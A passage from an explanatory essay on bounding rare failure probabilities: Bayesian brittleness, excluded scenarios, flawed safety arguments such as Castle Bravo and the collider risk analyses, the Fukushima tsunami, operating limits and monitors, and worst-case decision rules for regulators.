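- The analyst measures closeness between models by total variation, or by a weaker measure called the Prokhorov metric.
- The model gives no lump of probability to any single outcome, so the probability of an interval shrinks to zero with its width.
- The readings are more precise than some threshold, which depends on how far the model may change.

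No matter how small the permitted change is, some nearby model then gives a posterior estimate at least as high as essentially any value the original prior allowed, and another gives one at least as low. This holds for any number of readings. A related theorem applies when the prior specifies beliefs about only finitely many averages, such as the mean and variance.

Brittleness can require very precise data to be guaranteed. For one reading and a prior that specifies beliefs about the mean alone, the formula guarantees that the upper bound on the estimated mean rises from 0.5 to at least 0.9 if the reading is precise to about 10⁻⁶. If the prior covers the averages of X, X² and so on up to X⁵, the same guarantee requires a precision of about 10⁻²³, which no instrument has. Brittleness could also occur with less precise readings, because the formula gives a precision that is sufficient but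 may not be necessary.

These worst-case priors have to be designed around data that the analyst hasn't yet seen, so one could object that they are absurd. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in this kind of sensitivity analysis always depend on the data. They also show that milder restrictions do not remove the problem. In the example with a failure threshold of 0.75, suppose every candidate must give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. The upper bound on the posterior failure probability is then 1/(1 + 1/α²), which is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. The answer is stable at α = 1 only because every candidate gives the data the same probability, so the analyst learns nothing from the data.

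If the tolerance applies to each reading separately, it compounds like the step-by-step ratio caps. A tolerance of 1% per reading gives an upper bound of 0.88 after 100 readings and more than 0.9999 after 500. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to measure robustness than such worst-case bounds. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the brittleness does not seem to be due mainly to the Bayesian method and holds more generally.

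*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) argues that the result depends heavily on how closeness is measured. Total variation compares two models over all the data they might produce, but updating uses only the likelihood of the data that actually appeared. An overall measure like this can therefore miss a large difference at the observed data, just as it can miss one in the region where rare failures occur. If the models' likelihoods must instead be close for every possible dataset, small changes in the model produce limited changes in the posterior.

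Sprungk also proves a bound for changes in the prior when the likelihood stays fixed. If the likelihood is scaled so that it never exceeds 1, and Z is its average under the prior, then the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors. If the priors differ by 0.001 and Z is 0.1, the posteriors differ by at most 0.02. If Z is 10⁻⁶ instead, the bound is 2,000, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. Z usually falls as data become more plentiful or more precise, which makes the answer more sensitive to errors in the prior.

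One remedy, proposed by Miller and Dunson (2015) in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, is to condition on the model producing data close to the observations instead of matching them exactly. They approximate this by raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/α), where n is the number of observations and α is larger when the analyst expects smaller errors in the data. In one example, a coin is fair, but slight corruption of the data makes heads appear 51% of the time. With enough tosses, the standard method rejects the true hypothesis that the coin is fair, while the coarsened method with α = 1,250 continues to favour it.

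Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) report in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that coarsening is robust in many of their experiments but fails in some simple ones, and that it has no formal guarantee of correctness. Coarsening also limits how small a failure probability the data can support. With α = 1,250, even unlimited observations carry about as much weight as 1,250 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, 1,250 observations without a failure support an upper limit of only 0.24% on the failure probability. To claim a probability of 10⁻⁶, the analyst would again have to rely on the assumed shape of the tail.

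## What becomes of the scenarios that were left out?

When an analyst limits the calculation to a set S of inputs, such as waves up to a certain height or roads without snow, she leaves out all other inputs. The system can still encounter these excluded inputs in use, so its true failure probability includes any failures they cause. Excluding inputs differs from assuming the wrong distribution, which makes her misjudge how often an input occurs.

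Every failure happens with an input X that is either in S or outside it, so

P[failure] = P[failure and X in S] + P[failure and X outside S].

The analyst has no results for inputs outside S and must allow for the possibility that all of them fail. This gives

P[failure] ≤ P[failure and X in S] + P[X outside S].

If she used a distribution confined to S, her result is the probability of failure given that X is in S. This is at least P[failure and X in S], so she can safely use it in the formula.

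Suppose the computed failure probability within S is 10⁻⁷ and one input in 10,000 falls outside S. The bound on the overall failure probability is then 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the computed figure. Making the system a thousand times safer within S would lower the bound by only 0.1%.

The true failure probability may be much lower. If one in a hundred of the inputs outside S causes a failure, the total is 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But the analyst would have to study the inputs she left out to know how often they cause failures.

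The probabilities that separate inputs leave their permitted ranges can also add up. If a model has 50 inputs and each leaves its range with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one does so is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, whether or not the inputs are independent.

### How often do inputs leave the range?

To keep the second part of the bound to 10⁻⁶, the analyst has to show that at most one input in a million falls outside S. By the rule of three, this takes about three million independent observations with none outside. Showing directly that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶ would take just as many failure-free runs, so restricting the inputs has replaced one rare event to test for, a failure, with another, an input outside S.

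Conditions outside S are often easier to observe than failures, because detecting them takes only a record of the conditions, without running a slow model or waiting for an accident. A fleet of 10,000 delivery robots, each making one trip a day, would record three million trips in 300 days. If no trip went outside S, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a trip doing so would be 10⁻⁶. One such trip would raise the limit to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

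However, the observations may be far from independent. One snowstorm could push thousands of robots outside S on the same day. For weather that affects the whole fleet, 300 days of trips count as roughly 300 observations, which support an upper limit no lower than 1% per day. At a coastal site where each observation is the highest wave of the year, collecting three million observations would take three million years.

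Sometimes S is a list of scenarios rather than a range of numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published risk scenarios for AI tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually don't trace the whole path from hazard to harm. With such a list, it is hard to define what falls outside S, let alone measure its probability.

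### When the analysis itself is flawed

An analyst can also leave out a scenario without realising it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to support a general argument. A report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let D be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

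P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A).

The split between a sound and a flawed argument has the same form as the split between inputs inside and outside S. Suppose P(D | A), the probability of a disaster if the argument is sound, is 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total probability of a disaster is then about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

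They divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory:** In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which also produces heat, and his answer was more than a hundred times too low.
- **Model:** The physicists behind Castle Bravo understood the relevant theory but left out a reaction that mattered.
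- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

An argument is sound only if all three of its parts are adequate. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that the argument is flawed is about three in a thousand.

The evidence for such rates is indirect. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Safety reviews in physics may be more careful, and a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion. But many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

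Their main example is the risk from particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it could create strangelets. These are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. It relied on the fact that stars have survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause throughout the universe. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk.

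The safety case did contain a flaw. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. They corrected for this and obtained a limit of 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original. The episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but this one had not hidden a larger risk.

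The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it would create black holes. The physicists who analysed this risk published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small adds almost nothing to the total probability of disaster. If the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the total would still be about 10⁻¹⁸.

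Ord and colleagues also calculate how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepted an expected loss of 1,000 lives, P(D | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a one in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They call the numbers only illustrative, but say nobody had given a substantial argument for a probability that low.

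### Objections to the argument

When the reported probability is 10⁻⁹, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that when the reported probability is moderate, a flaw in the argument can just as easily mean the true risk is lower.

A second objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It also discusses a similar worry, called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any action by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster.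 The paper says this worry has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Ord and colleagues may also have made a mistake, so they apply the argument to their own work. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the reported 10⁻⁹ at face value, the remaining 10% chance that 10⁻⁶ is right gives an overall estimate of about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported figure.

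A harder problem is that nobody knows P(D | not A). If a proof of safety is flawed, the analyst is left with the probability of danger she would have assigned without it, which may already be very low. In the example that gave one in a million, lowering P(D | not A) from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the reported figure. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(D | not A) is the most difficult term to estimate. Their formula therefore shows that a reported 10⁻⁹ can't settle the matter by itself, but it doesn't give the right probability.

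Using several separate arguments can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines the conclusion. The LHC analysis used three. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. If each argument had a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a thousand. That chance would be higher if the arguments could share a mistake.

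Some very small probabilities can be trusted. Ord and colleagues mention that lottery organisers couldn't operate without predicting probabilities below one in a million, but those organisers also build the machine that draws the numbers.

### The wave that Fukushima Daiichi was not built for

Nuclear plant designers can't control which waves reach a plant. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's east coast sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The fuel in three reactors melted, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the causes in a 2015 report by its director general.

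According to IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the designers took their flood level from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific after a 1960 earthquake in Chile and reached 3.1 metres at a nearby port. They had no records of tsunamis from sources close to the site, and they treated the lack of records as support for the 3.1-metre level. The main heights in the plant's history were:

| | Height |
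|---|---|
| Original design level | 3.1 m |
| Tsunami that the seawalls could hold back | 5.5 m |
| Estimate by the plant's operator in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Operator's trial calculation, made between 2007 and 2009 | about 15 m |
| Largest wave on 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

(The last two figures are run-up heights, which measure how high the water reaches at its furthest point inland.)

The seawalls stopped the first wave, which was 4 to 5 metres high. The second arrived about ten minutes later and flooded the site.

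The 6.1-metre estimate used a standard method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002. Its model assumed that no earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima would generate a tsunami. Better data on tides and the sea floor could therefore refine the estimate, but couldn't make it account for a tsunami from that stretch. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), responded to the estimate by raising the motors of some cooling pumps, but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators.

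The trial calculation dropped that assumption. It placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast and predicted a wave that would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), decided the question needed further study. TEPCO and other power companies asked the engineering society to review its tsunami models, and the review was still under way when the tsunami struck. TEPCO took no interim precautions, and NISA did not demand any.

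The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, NAIIC, found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. It also accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. The company cited a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, but also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base safety assessments on, which helped it postpone countermeasures. NISA had told operators that they did not need to consider a complete loss of power because the probability was small, and then asked them to write the justification.

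After the accident, officials often described the tsunami as "beyond assumptions". The Japanese government's investigation committee, in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, says the phrase can mean either that nobody could have predicted an event with the best available knowledge, or that the event exceeded a limit planners had set because they judged larger events improbable and had limited money. The committee concludes that the second meaning applied here. It adds that planners had labelled extremely rare earthquakes and tsunamis a "residual risk" and never examined them in depth.

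The committee also criticises the data behind the probability estimates, which came from earthquakes with detailed records. Researchers had left out older earthquakes known only from historical documents, because their source and size were hard to model. This excluded many of the rarest events before anyone calculated a probability.

Even a complete record could not have ruled out a substantial risk. If no wave had been too high for the seawalls in 400 years, the yearly chance of one could still have been as high as about 0.75% by the rule of three, or 26% over a 40-year plant life. Floods at other plants also suggested that the risk was not negligible. The IAEA lists three plants, in France, India and Japan, where flooding reached reactors or cooling equipment in the 12 years before the accident. If there were roughly 200 nuclear power sites worldwide, that is about one flood per 800 site-years.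 This estimate is rough, because the list may be incomplete and the flood in Japan came from a broken pipe.

In TEPCO's defence, the trial calculation was not an agreed forecast. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, and the earthquake in the calculation released only about a tenth of the energy of the real one, so the match in wave height doesn't prove that the calculation was right. But TEPCO didn't need an agreed probability to ask what a 15-metre wave would do to the plant, or whether the generators could survive it.

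The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and only one was still supplying power after the flood. The flood was a common cause of failure that disabled the other twelve, or equipment they depended on, all at once.

The earthquake also exceeded the plant's design assumptions, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features, which it attributes to the large safety margins in Japanese earthquake design. NAIIC is less sure, because much of the equipment can't yet be inspected, and it thinks the shaking may have caused a small coolant leak in one reactor. If the IAEA is right, failure outside S was unlikely from shaking and almost certain from flooding. A designer who studies only S can't discover this difference.

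### Holding the system to the analysed range

For many systems, the main remedy is to enforce S rather than assume that inputs will stay inside it. An operating limit, such as a maximum speed, does this directly. Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting for which they designed the driving system. An input filter rejects data or requests outside a permitted set. A monitor raises an alarm when operating conditions leave S, so that the system can stop or hand over control.

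Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They recommend the same combination for AI, but note that developers can't yet explain the internal workings of their models well enough to give strong guarantees. An enforced limit on inputs doesn't require that understanding, although someone still has to show that the system is safe within the limit.

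Let r be the probability that an input falls outside S, and m the share of those inputs that the monitor misses. If the system always stops safely after an alarm, then

P[failure] ≤ P[failure and X in S] + r × m.

With r = 10⁻³ and m = 1%, the inputs that get past the monitor add at most 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. Without the monitor, the excluded inputs could add up to 10⁻³.

Testing two modest claims takes less effort than testing one extreme claim only if testers create the inputs outside S themselves, and then the result depends on how well their examples match the real ones. By the rule of three, about 3,000 clean observations support r ≤ 10⁻³, and 300 outside inputs with no misses support m ≤ 1%. Showing a probability of 10⁻⁵ directly would take 300,000 observations. But if one input in a thousand falls outside S, collecting 300 outside inputs from normal operation also takes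 about 300,000 inputs.

The miss rate has to hold for the *dangerous* inputs that the system will receive, because an average over a test set can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1% of the outside inputs in the test set would cause a failure, and the monitor misses exactly those. Its miss rate is 1%, but it prevents no failures. If outside inputs occur with probability 10⁻³ in real use and half of them are dangerous, the remaining failure probability is 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times the 10⁻⁵ calculated from the 1% miss rate.

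This pattern is plausible because the system and its monitor may share a weakness. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a car's camera can prevent a monitor that uses the same camera from detecting how thick the fog is. A hostile user can also search for inputs that the monitor misses. The relevant miss rate is then the rate on the inputs that user finds, which may be close to 100%.

Stopping can also fail. If it goes wrong in 1% of cases, the 10⁻³ of inputs outside S add almost another 10⁻⁵ to the risk, so a perfect monitor would only halve what remains. At Fukushima, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when sensors detected the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the flood then disabled the cooling. An automated car that stops because of sudden snow may likewise end up in a lane of moving traffic.

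### How well do people keep to the limits?

Some limits depend on people following a procedure. Hospital staff, for example, have strong reasons to give the prescribed dose of a medicine, but Ord and colleagues cite studies of drug charts that imply dose errors in about 1–2% of cases. They use this figure to judge how often experts make simple calculation mistakes, and it also roughly indicates how reliably trained people keep to a numerical limit. If drivers switched on an automated system outside its design domain in 1% of trips, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ inside the domain would be almost no guide to the overall risk.

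Organisations can also change the limit on paper without changing the system. Fukushima Daiichi's original design allowed for a ground acceleration of 265 gal (about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity). In 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report stating that one of the plant's reactors was safe up to 600 gal. According to NAIIC, the assessment covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important safety installations. TEPCO learned from its assessments that the plant needed many reinforcements to meet the new guideline. It postponed its deadline for the full assessment from June 2009 to January 2016, and had reinforced nothing on the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck.

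A system can also fail while it stays within its limits. DNV explains that engineers often calculate a safe operating envelope from a simplified model, and that the envelope can include unsafe conditions that the model missed. In its adaptive cruise control example, a car has to brake safely behind another. A more realistic simulation revealed failures in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe envelope. A monitor that kept the car exactly within that envelope would not have prevented them.

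### What the limits cost

A monitor can allow for dangerous edges and imperfect sensors by raising the alarm before the limit is reached. Suppose a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the next one, and its sensor has a standard error of 1 metre. To miss no more than 1% of cases at the limit, the monitor must raise the alarm at a measured distance of 22.3 metres. The car then can't use most of the distances between 20 and 22.3 metres, even if the analysis found them safe.

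False alarms are often a larger problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trips go outside S. A monitor with a 1% miss rate stops 99 of them. If it also stops 1% of the ordinary trips, that adds 999 needless stops, or about ten for every justified one. Stopping can also cause accidents. If one needless stop in a thousand does, these stops add 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, as much as the outside trips that the monitor misses.

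Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangerous inputs. Suppose the monitor gives each trip a score, and the scores of ordinary and outside trips follow two bell curves of equal width. If an alarm threshold gives 1% misses and 1% false alarms, moving it to cut false alarms to 0.1% raises the miss rate to about 6%. Moving it to cut misses to 0.1% instead would stop about 6% of ordinary trips. Reducing both rates at once requires a better monitor.

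These costs give operators a reason to resist or delay limits. NAIIC found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they would have interfered with running its plants. A company that loses money with every stop will also be tempted to loosen the threshold on its monitor, which raises the miss rate that the safety case relies on.

For hazards that no monitor can keep out, such as a tsunami, engineers can reduce the damage when an input leaves S. The IAEA notes that Fukushima Daiichi's key safety equipment was neither in watertight rooms nor on higher ground. The one generator that kept working stood in a separate building at a higher elevation and was air-cooled, so it didn't need the flooded seawater pumps. It powered the safety systems of Unit 6, whose fuel did not melt.

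## How should a decision rest on a restricted analysis?

An analyst who has computed a range of failure probabilities still has to advise someone on whether to use the system. Let u(d, x) be the utility of action d when the input is x, a number that measures how good the outcome is. A decision-maker who knew the true distribution P would pick the action with the highest expected utility, E_P[u(d, X)]. If she knows only that P belongs to the permissible class A, she needs a rule for cases where different actions are best under different distributions in A.

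One option is to ignore all of them except the reference distribution P₀ and maximise expected utility under that. Another is to judge each action by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in A gives it, and to pick the action for which this figure is highest:

max over d of min over P in A of E_P[u(d, X)].

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) gives conditions on a person's preferences under which she chooses as if she followed this worst-case rule. Statisticians call the rule gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter they use for the class of distributions, and usually state it as minimising the largest expected loss. A compromise associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives the worst expected utility a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α.

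The size of the class A determines how cautious the worst-case rule is. The rule is ordinary expected utility if A contains one distribution, but if A contains every distribution on a set of inputs, only the worst input matters.

### A break-even example

Suppose that using a system is worth 1, a failure subtracts 100,000, and not using the system is worth 0. If p is the failure probability, the expected value of use is 1 − 100,000p, which breaks even at p = 10⁻⁵. Jin and Sun's analysis of a roof truss gives a realistic range for p. Partial information established only that p lay between 0 and 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, while a fully specified reference distribution gave 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. The expected value of use therefore ranges from −7.6 to 1, and is 0.95 under the reference distribution.

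| Rule | Value of use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under the reference distribution | 0.95 | Use |
| Worst case | −7.6 | Refuse |
| Hurwicz, 10% weight on the worst case | 0.14 | Use |
| Hurwicz, 50% weight on the worst case | −3.3 | Refuse |
| 10% worst case, 10% best case, 80% reference | 0.10 | Use |

Under the Hurwicz rule, she switches from using the system to refusing it when α exceeds 11.6%. When the lower end of the range is zero, as it often is for rare failures, she accepts the system if α times the upper bound is at most 10⁻⁵. This is equivalent to the worst-case rule with a looser limit. For example, an α of 10% raises the permitted upper bound from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴.

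*Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022), a survey of methods for US regulators, describes the variant in the last row. It also discusses a model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which the decision-maker assigns a probability to each candidate distribution and then adjusts for her dislike of not knowing which is right. If she gives the worst distribution a 10% chance and the reference distribution 90%, the average value of use is 0.09, and she accepts. If she doubles negative expected values before averaging, the result is −0.67, and she refuses. Farber notes that this model is hard to apply when nobody can assign probabilities to the candidates.

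Refusing approval can also lead to a net loss. Suppose the same decision covers 1,000 buildings. If the reference distribution is right, refusal gives up benefits of 1,000 to avoid an expected loss of 50, a net loss of about 950. If the worst distribution is right, approval produces an expected net loss of about 7,600. Even under the worst distribution, there is a 92% chance that no building fails (if failures are independent), so decision-makers probably won't learn from experience which decision was right.

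Other actions can reduce the value lost through caution. Suppose reinforcement lowers the system's value by 0.3 and makes failure 20 times less likely under every distribution. The worst-case value of a reinforced system is 0.7 − 0.43 = 0.27, so under the worst-case rule it is now best to reinforce the system and use it. If the reference distribution is right, this yields 0.25 less than using the system as it is, whereas refusal would yield 0.95 less. Farber describes a method from the research organisation RAND for finding such options systematically. Analysts test each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, identify the conditions under which it does badly, and redesign it.

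The answer also depends on which system would be used if the new one were refused. If it is an old system that is equally useful but has a failure probability of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the worst-case value of refusing is −19, and the worst-case rule then favours the new system.

### When the distributions disagree

Owhadi and colleagues certify a system if the upper bound is no higher than the tolerance, reject it if the lower bound is above the tolerance, and otherwise report that they cannot decide. Under this rule, the original example is undecided because the tolerance, 10⁻⁵, falls between the two bounds.

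*Objective and Subjective Rationality* relates this kind of indecision to the worst-case rule. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. Neither using the system nor refusing it meets that test here, because use is better if p is 0 and refusal is better if p is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. A choice is "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's, a test that at least one option always passes. Under the second test, "cannot decide" becomes "refuse", so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the system.

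### A game against nature

The worst-case rule is easier to analyse as a game against an imaginary opponent, nature. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) set up a game in which the decision-maker chooses an action and nature chooses the input, or a distribution for it. The game is zero-sum, so nature gains whatever the decision-maker loses. They assume that nature's choice does not depend on the decision-maker's action, so the two effectively move at the same time.

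A well-known experiment with two urns illustrates the worst-case rule. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colours in unknown proportions. Farber reports that most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. The worst-case rule explains this preference because, if the share of red in the second urn could be anything, a bet on either colour could have almost no chance of winning. No single belief about the second urn explains it, since someone who thinks it has too few red balls should be happy to bet on blue.

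A player who must bet on the unknown urn can toss a coin to choose the colour, which makes her chance of winning one half whatever the urn contains. If Nature, the opposing player, fills the urn with equal numbers of each colour, she cannot do better than one half. Neither side can then gain by changing its choice alone, and game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point.

In the break-even example, the decision-maker can guarantee 0 by refusing. The class includes distributions with a failure probability p of at least 10⁻⁵, and under any of these she cannot expect more than 0. Refusal is therefore also the best action for someone who is sure that p is, say, 2 × 10⁻⁵. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, the best worst-case action is also a best response to one particular distribution in the class, the one under which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest.

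The result implies that someone who refuses the roof truss under the worst-case rule acts as if its failure probability were at least 20 times the reference value. She can check her decision by asking an engineer whether it is reasonable to believe the probability is that high.

The order of moves matters more once there are data. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) considers decisions whose payoffs depend on something that data can narrow to a range but not determine. For a failure probability, this might be the shape of the tail beyond the most extreme observation. In the paper's game, nature chooses the undetermined part after seeing the data. The decision-maker can average over what she might learn about the rest, but she must still prepare for the worst tail consistent with it.

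### Objections to the worst-case rule

The worst permitted distribution is often one that nobody thinks is realistic. In the roof-truss calculation, Jin and Sun could find the upper bound by considering only distributions in which four of the inputs each take at most 24 distinct values, whereas real loads and concrete strengths vary smoothly. A defender of the method can reply that the problem is the choice of class, and that an engineer who is confident that loads vary smoothly and have a single peak should add that constraint and recompute the bound. For a single input with a known mean and variance, requiring a single peak reduces the bound to 4/9 of its previous value. A similar reduction for the truss would still leave the bound at 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times the break-even point.

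I find the dependence on the boundary of the class harder to answer.

Suppose the reference distribution is right except that, with probability η, the input comes from an unknown source that might always cause failure. The upper bound is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷ + η, so the worst-case rule favours use if η is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ and refusal otherwise. By the rule of three, confirming that η is below this level would take about 316,000 observations with no sign of the unknown source. An analyst without that much data has to choose η by judgement, and that choice determines whether the rule favours use or refusal.

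Other rules also have sharp boundaries, since someone who relies on the reference distribution changes her decision when its failure probability crosses 10⁻⁵. But an analyst can usually estimate a reference distribution from data, while the edge of a class depends on which distributions she is willing to rule out. Farber treats this as a question for elected or appointed officials, who under the Hurwicz rule have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be in weighing them. He thinks it better to put these value judgements openly to officials than to conceal them in technical analysis.

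Under the worst-case rule, an operator also compares options only by their worst cases. Suppose the operator must choose between the roof truss and a system whose failure probability is known to be exactly 8.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second has a slightly better worst case, −7.5 compared with −7.6, so an operator following the rule would choose it. Yet the truss would be better under every distribution except those that put its failure probability at the very top of its range, and under the reference distribution it would be about 170 times safer. Grünwald and Dawid, who neither recommend nor reject the worst-case rule, caution that all minimax approaches have problems.

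Farber calls the rule a "blunt tool", particularly when precaution is very expensive. He reports that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading critic of the precautionary principle, nevertheless supports it for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards to ensure regulators apply it sensibly. In a milder version of Sunstein's proposal, regulators choose a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost. This version would favour reinforcing the truss at a cost of 0.3, but perhaps not at 0.9.

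Another defence, from Farber, is that if two available models have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may differ from both. In the urn experiment, this would be like finding that the urn also contains green balls. The argument supports caution, but it also implies that the worst case in the class may not be the worst case in reality.

Theorists also disagree about what the set of distributions represents. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from a person's preferences, so a large set could reflect either poor evidence or a strong dislike of uncertainty. Nehring (2016) describes a tendency in such theories for aversion to ambiguity to obscure the ambiguity itself, meaning ignorance of the true distribution. A regulator needs to separate the two by using evidence to choose which distributions she permits and letting her attitude to risk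 affect only the rule she applies to them.

### Who chooses the class?

The person who proposes a class often gains from making it narrow. Adding a restriction can never raise the upper bound, so a company seeking approval can benefit from any restriction the regulator accepts, even a false one.

Limited liability strengthens this incentive. Suppose the company in the break-even example receives the whole benefit of 1 but has only 5,000 in assets to pay for a failure. Its break-even probability is then 1/5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the entire range. Even under the worst distribution, it expects to gain 0.57 from approval, while the expected net loss across everyone is 7.6. The company therefore has no financial reason to find out whether a convenient assumption is false, whereas an insurer that had to cover the full 100,000 would have one.

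A company can also choose its assumptions after seeing the results. Owhadi and colleagues bound the probability that a steel ball fails to pierce a plate. Assuming only independent inputs and a range for the average size of the hole, they get an upper bound of 37.9%. A uniform distribution over the permitted inputs gives 3.8%. They point out that someone who already knew the true probability could easily find assumptions that give a bound close to it, but this would avoid the question of how to choose assumptions without that knowledge. A company that knows what figure the regulator wants can likewise choose assumptions to reach it.

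The regulator can also have the opposite incentive. The public may blame her for an accident at a plant she approved, but is less likely to notice the benefits lost when she refuses a safe one. She may then insist on a class of input distributions so wide that no system can pass.

Several arrangements make this kind of manipulation harder. The regulator and the applicant can agree on the class of permitted distributions before anyone computes the bound. The regulator can also require evidence for each restriction and ask the applicant to report the bound with and without it. If removing the independence assumption raises the bound from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, she knows to question the evidence for independence. An independent auditor can check the evidence, although an auditor chosen and paid by the applicant may share the applicant's interest in a narrow class.

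Touzet and colleagues write that nobody has yet settled who should build risk models for advanced AI, who should audit them, how to share the results or which international bodies should set the standards. In one arrangement they suggest, regulators require developers to model risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This fixes the limits before the developer knows its result. To prevent the developer from choosing a favourable class of input distributions, the regulator would also have to fix the main assumptions or have the auditors test them.

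### Required scenarios in nuclear power and banking

Regulators can avoid part of the problem by writing the scenarios themselves. US nuclear rules have long required designers to assume that the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system breaks completely, and to show that emergency cooling would still work if one safety component also failed. A company can't escape this requirement by arguing that such a break has a probability of 10⁻⁸.

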